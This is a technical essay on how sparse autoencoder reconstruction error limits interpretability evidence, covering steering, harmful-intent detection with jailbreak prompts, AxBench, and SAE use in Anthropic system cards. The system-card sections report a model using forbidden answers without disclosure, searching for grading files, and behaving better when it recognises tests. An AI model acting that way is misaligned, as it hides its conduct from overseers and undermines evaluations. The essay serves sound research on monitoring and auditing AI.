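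| Share of deception that activates the latent | Chance of deception if active | Chance of deception if inactive |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.0% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 98.2% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 91.7% | 9.1% |

If a latent misses most cases of a concept, its activation can still be strong evidence that the concept is present, but its inactivity is almost no evidence that the concept is absent. When the latent is inactive, the chance that the concept is present is still 9.1%, close to the 10% we would have assumed without an SAE. Misses are also harder to measure than false alarms, because they don't appear among the texts that activate the latent.

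Claiming that a list of causes is complete means ruling out any others that matter, which requires a low miss rate for every relevant feature. Error nodes in circuit diagrams show part of what is missing.

Comparisons between causes are safe only if the gap between them is large enough that the error could not reverse their order. Suppose a circuit diagram shows latent A adding 2.0 to a token's logit, latent B adding 1.5 and an error node adding 1.0. If the error node's contribution belongs to the same feature as B, that feature adds 2.5 in total, which is more than A. An error node that added only 0.1 would be less of a concern, although a small total can also be the sum of large contributions that cancel.

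### Why interventions survive a poor reconstruction

Steering means changing a model's activations while it runs in order to change its output. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, use a common method that sets one latent's coefficient to a chosen value α and then adds the original reconstruction error back. If the latent has the direction d and its original coefficient was z, the new activation is

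x̂ + (α − z)d + (x − x̂) = x + (α − z)d

The reconstruction x̂ cancels out, so two SAEs with the same d and z would produce the same edit, even if one had an FVU of 0.05 and the other 0.50.

A successful intervention is good evidence that the direction can change the behaviour. It is weaker evidence for the label, because the direction may combine several features. For example, a "Python" direction may have absorbed "code". An unsuccessful intervention is much less informative. If removing a latent changes nothing, the model may still be using the concept through other latents or through the part of the activation that the SAE missed.

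### Detecting harmful intent

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tested whether SAE latents could detect harmful intent in users' requests. They expected a classifier with only a few latents to work better on unfamiliar prompts than an ordinary linear probe. A linear probe can use the whole activation, so it has more opportunity to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

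They used layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and trained on 4,046 prompts from public sets of harmful and harmless requests. To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks, texts meant to get around a model's safeguards, to some of the harmful prompts. Other prompts looked harmful but included an instruction that made them innocent, such as counting the words. A separate set of 3,850 prompts came from different sources and included jailbreaks and innocent instructions absent from the training data.

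The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on new prompts similar to the training data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar set. AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one. The best single latent did worse than the probe. Classifiers with five or more latents were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but lost more accuracy on unfamiliar ones than the linear probe did, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data helped but did not close the gap.

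The team also trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions. These probes were not limited to a few latents, so any drop in performance compared with probes on the original activations comes from the reconstruction error.

| Loss in score from using reconstructions | Training prompts | Similar new prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope SAE | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
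| SAE trained further on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

If these losses are in AUROC, like the study's other scores, the chance of ranking a harmless prompt above a harmful one rose from about 0.1% to about 5% on unfamiliar prompts. A test on familiar prompts would have barely revealed the problem, because the loss there was 27 times smaller. Many directions can separate the training prompts, and the SAE may have weakened the ones that also work on new jailbreaks, so the result does not show that the error contains a single "harmful intent" feature.

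The team concluded that current SAEs do not find the concepts this task requires. They left open whether the SAEs had failed to learn the concept of harmful intent or the model has no single concept of it. This and other disappointing results led them to give SAE research a lower priority.

Sam Marks, who co-wrote *Sparse Feature Circuits*, objected that sparse classifiers might not beat linear probes even with a perfect SAE. In his view, the comparison tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few understandable concepts, and that could be false. This objection is fair, but it does not affect the test on reconstructions, in which a perfect SAE would have lost nothing.

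The SAEs did help in one way, by revealing that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, for example in whether they ended in brackets. The team removed these differences before the comparison, which also helped the linear probe, since it might otherwise have learned them.

### AxBench and the replies

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with other methods at detecting concepts and at steering models towards them. It used two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with 500 concepts per layer. Each concept was the published label of a Gemma Scope latent, and a language model wrote example texts with and without it. For steering, another model rated from 0 to 2 how well each output included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the score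 zero.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE, latent chosen by published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |

LoRA finetunes a model by training small additions to its weights. Difference in means subtracts the average activation on texts without a concept from the average on texts with it, and uses the result as a direction.

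Reconstruction error explains little of the SAEs' poor performance, because neither test used the reconstruction. Wu and colleagues used the latent's coefficient as the detection score, and steered by adding the latent's direction to the original activation. Bad labels were a much bigger problem for detection. Using 144 labelled texts per concept to choose latents, instead of relying on published labels, closed 90% of the gap to the best method. But word counts did almost as well, so part of the test may only require spotting particular words.

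Better labels did not improve steering. According to *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), this is because most latents either respond to a concept in the input or promote it in the output, and few do both. When latents were selected for their effect on the output, SAEs scored highest among the methods that edit activations at layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B. At layer 20, they reached 90.7% of the best method's score.

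In their reply to *AxBench*, Jørgensen and Hansen matched latents to user tags, such as "baseball" or "dinosaur", on posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums and kept the 50 best matches. On several forums, these latents steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA did in *AxBench*, where it scored about 0.6 on this model. Prompting still did better, and their method did not work well on Llama 3.1 8B.

The two papers test different things. *AxBench* starts with published labels and measures how well the matching latents work. Jørgensen and Hansen searched for concepts that the SAE captured well, so their result shows that some latents steer well, but not that an SAE has a good latent for whatever concept someone needs. Their concepts were also simpler, which raised the scores for prompting too. The automatic ratings were sometimes too harsh. For example, when Jørgensen and Hansen steered the model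 with a "Spain" latent, it wrote a code comment in Spanish and received a zero for the concept.

Jørgensen and Hansen also found that SAEs with very few active latents steered about as well as SAEs with more. Having fewer active latents usually means a larger reconstruction error, so this result fits the calculation above, in which the error cancels out.

An interpretable latent may steer poorly. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), Wang, Hu and colleagues trained 90 SAEs and found a rank correlation of 0.30 between interpretability and steering scores. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable of two SAEs steered better about 65% of the time. The correlation disappeared when they used only the latents with the largest effect on the model's confidence in its next token. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) suggests that steering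 may improve if researchers include related latents that have split from the same feature. A weak result with one latent is therefore poor evidence that the model does not use the concept.

### SAE evidence in system cards

Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests, used an SAE to compare an early version of the model with the final one. Several latents for fake or fictional content were among the ten whose activity had increased most on tests that tempt the model to misbehave. Anthropic took this as a sign that the final version represented the tests as artificial more strongly than the early one did.

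The card says that the SAE's reconstruction error "remained stable" between versions of the model, but gives no figure and does not discuss how the error affects each conclusion. Stable error suggests that the SAE works about equally well on both versions. However, the error can keep the same average size while its contents change, and a ranking of latents would not show that change.

Anthropic then tested whether these representations affect behaviour. The researchers suppressed the directions of ten latents related to fiction, simulations or tests, and four directions computed from contrasting prompts without an SAE. The unaltered model never misbehaved in 100 scenarios, and it said it was being tested in more than 80% of them. Suppressing some of the directions caused misbehaviour in up to 8% or 9% of scenarios, while suppressing ten random latents caused none. Reconstruction error puts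 this result at little risk. A more serious concern, which Anthropic acknowledges, is that the directions might combine awareness of being tested with a tendency to behave well.

Anthropic also reports in the card that the comparison between versions revealed no latents related to deception or secrecy, but warns that the experiments are "far from airtight". The warning is justified because the comparison looked only for latents whose activity had changed. It would have missed a deception latent that was equally active in both versions, as well as any form of deception for which the SAE had no latent.

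Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview relies more heavily on latents. During training, the researchers flagged transcripts in which latents for concepts such as deception or unsafe behaviour were unusually active, and reviewed the most worrying groups by hand. In one transcript, a "strategic manipulation" latent was active while the model searched for files that showed how its work would be graded. People can check such a case by reading what the model did, so a false alarm does little harm, but nobody reviews the transcripts that the latents fail to flag.

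One conclusion in this card depends on latents being inactive. An early version of the model had instructions not to read certain database records that contained the answer to its task. It wrote an overly broad search query, saw the answer and used it without saying so. Anthropic reports that no concerning latents were active when the model wrote the query, "suggesting that this was genuinely accidental". The card's description of the SAE doesn't include its reconstruction error, and the discussion of this case doesn't estimate how often the relevant latents stay inactive when a violation is deliberate.

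Latents for cheating became strongly active in the same transcript once the answer appeared, which is some evidence that the SAE could represent at least some forms of cheating in this setting. But a latent could be active when a model has seen an answer and not when it is planning to look at one. A better test would measure how often the latents are active in transcripts where a model wrote similar queries on purpose.

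The same card shows that a real causal effect can be hard to interpret. Strengthening a latent for "unsafe and risky code" made the model less likely to hunt for login credentials, because it refused more often. Weakening the latent also made the model less likely to hunt for them, because it tried ordinary methods instead. Someone who tested only one of these changes could easily have misinterpreted what the latent does.

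### SAEs as tools for discovery

Peng and colleagues argue that researchers should use SAEs to discover unknown concepts rather than to act on known ones. In the studies unfavourable to SAEs, the researcher specifies the concept in advance, for example to detect it or steer towards it, which a linear probe or a prompt can do without an SAE. In the more successful studies, researchers are trying to find the concept, as when they ask what makes people click on a news headline. An SAE can help with this because it provides thousands of candidates without anyone having to think of them first.

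If researchers use an SAE only to suggest hypotheses and then confirm them by other means, reconstruction error should arguably lead only to missed discoveries, because the checks should catch false suggestions. The formatting differences in the DeepMind study are an example. Once researchers had found them with the SAE, anyone could confirm them by counting brackets, regardless of the SAE's quality.

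The defence that partial findings are still useful fails when a conclusion depends on nothing having been missed. A researcher studying why people click on headlines can overlook one reason and still publish the others. In a safety audit, the overlooked behaviour may be the one that matters, and the auditors would then wrongly conclude that the model is safe.

Missed concepts can also make a false explanation look true, even after independent confirmation. Suppose 20% of headlines name a celebrity, and people click on 10% of those and 2% of the rest. Half of the celebrity headlines and a tenth of the others express surprise, but surprise has no effect on clicks. People will then click on 6.4% of the headlines that express surprise and 3.0% of the rest. If the SAE has a latent for surprise but none for celebrities, surprise will look like an explanation for the clicks, and new data will confirm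 the correlation. Researchers would have to randomly vary whether headlines express surprise to find out that it makes no difference.

The confirmation also has to be independent of the SAE, so steering with the same latent or training a second SAE is not enough.

Sometimes no independent check is available. Marks thinks most of the value of interpretability lies in overseeing a model's reasoning when nobody has data that isolates the part they care about. For example, it may be hard to find data that distinguishes a model that says what it believes from one that says what it thinks people believe. A member of the DeepMind team doubted that such cases would arise in practice if developers put enough effort into creating the data. If Marks is right, independent checks are least available where interpretability would be most useful, because researchers need such data to train a probe or measure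 how often a latent misses the concept.
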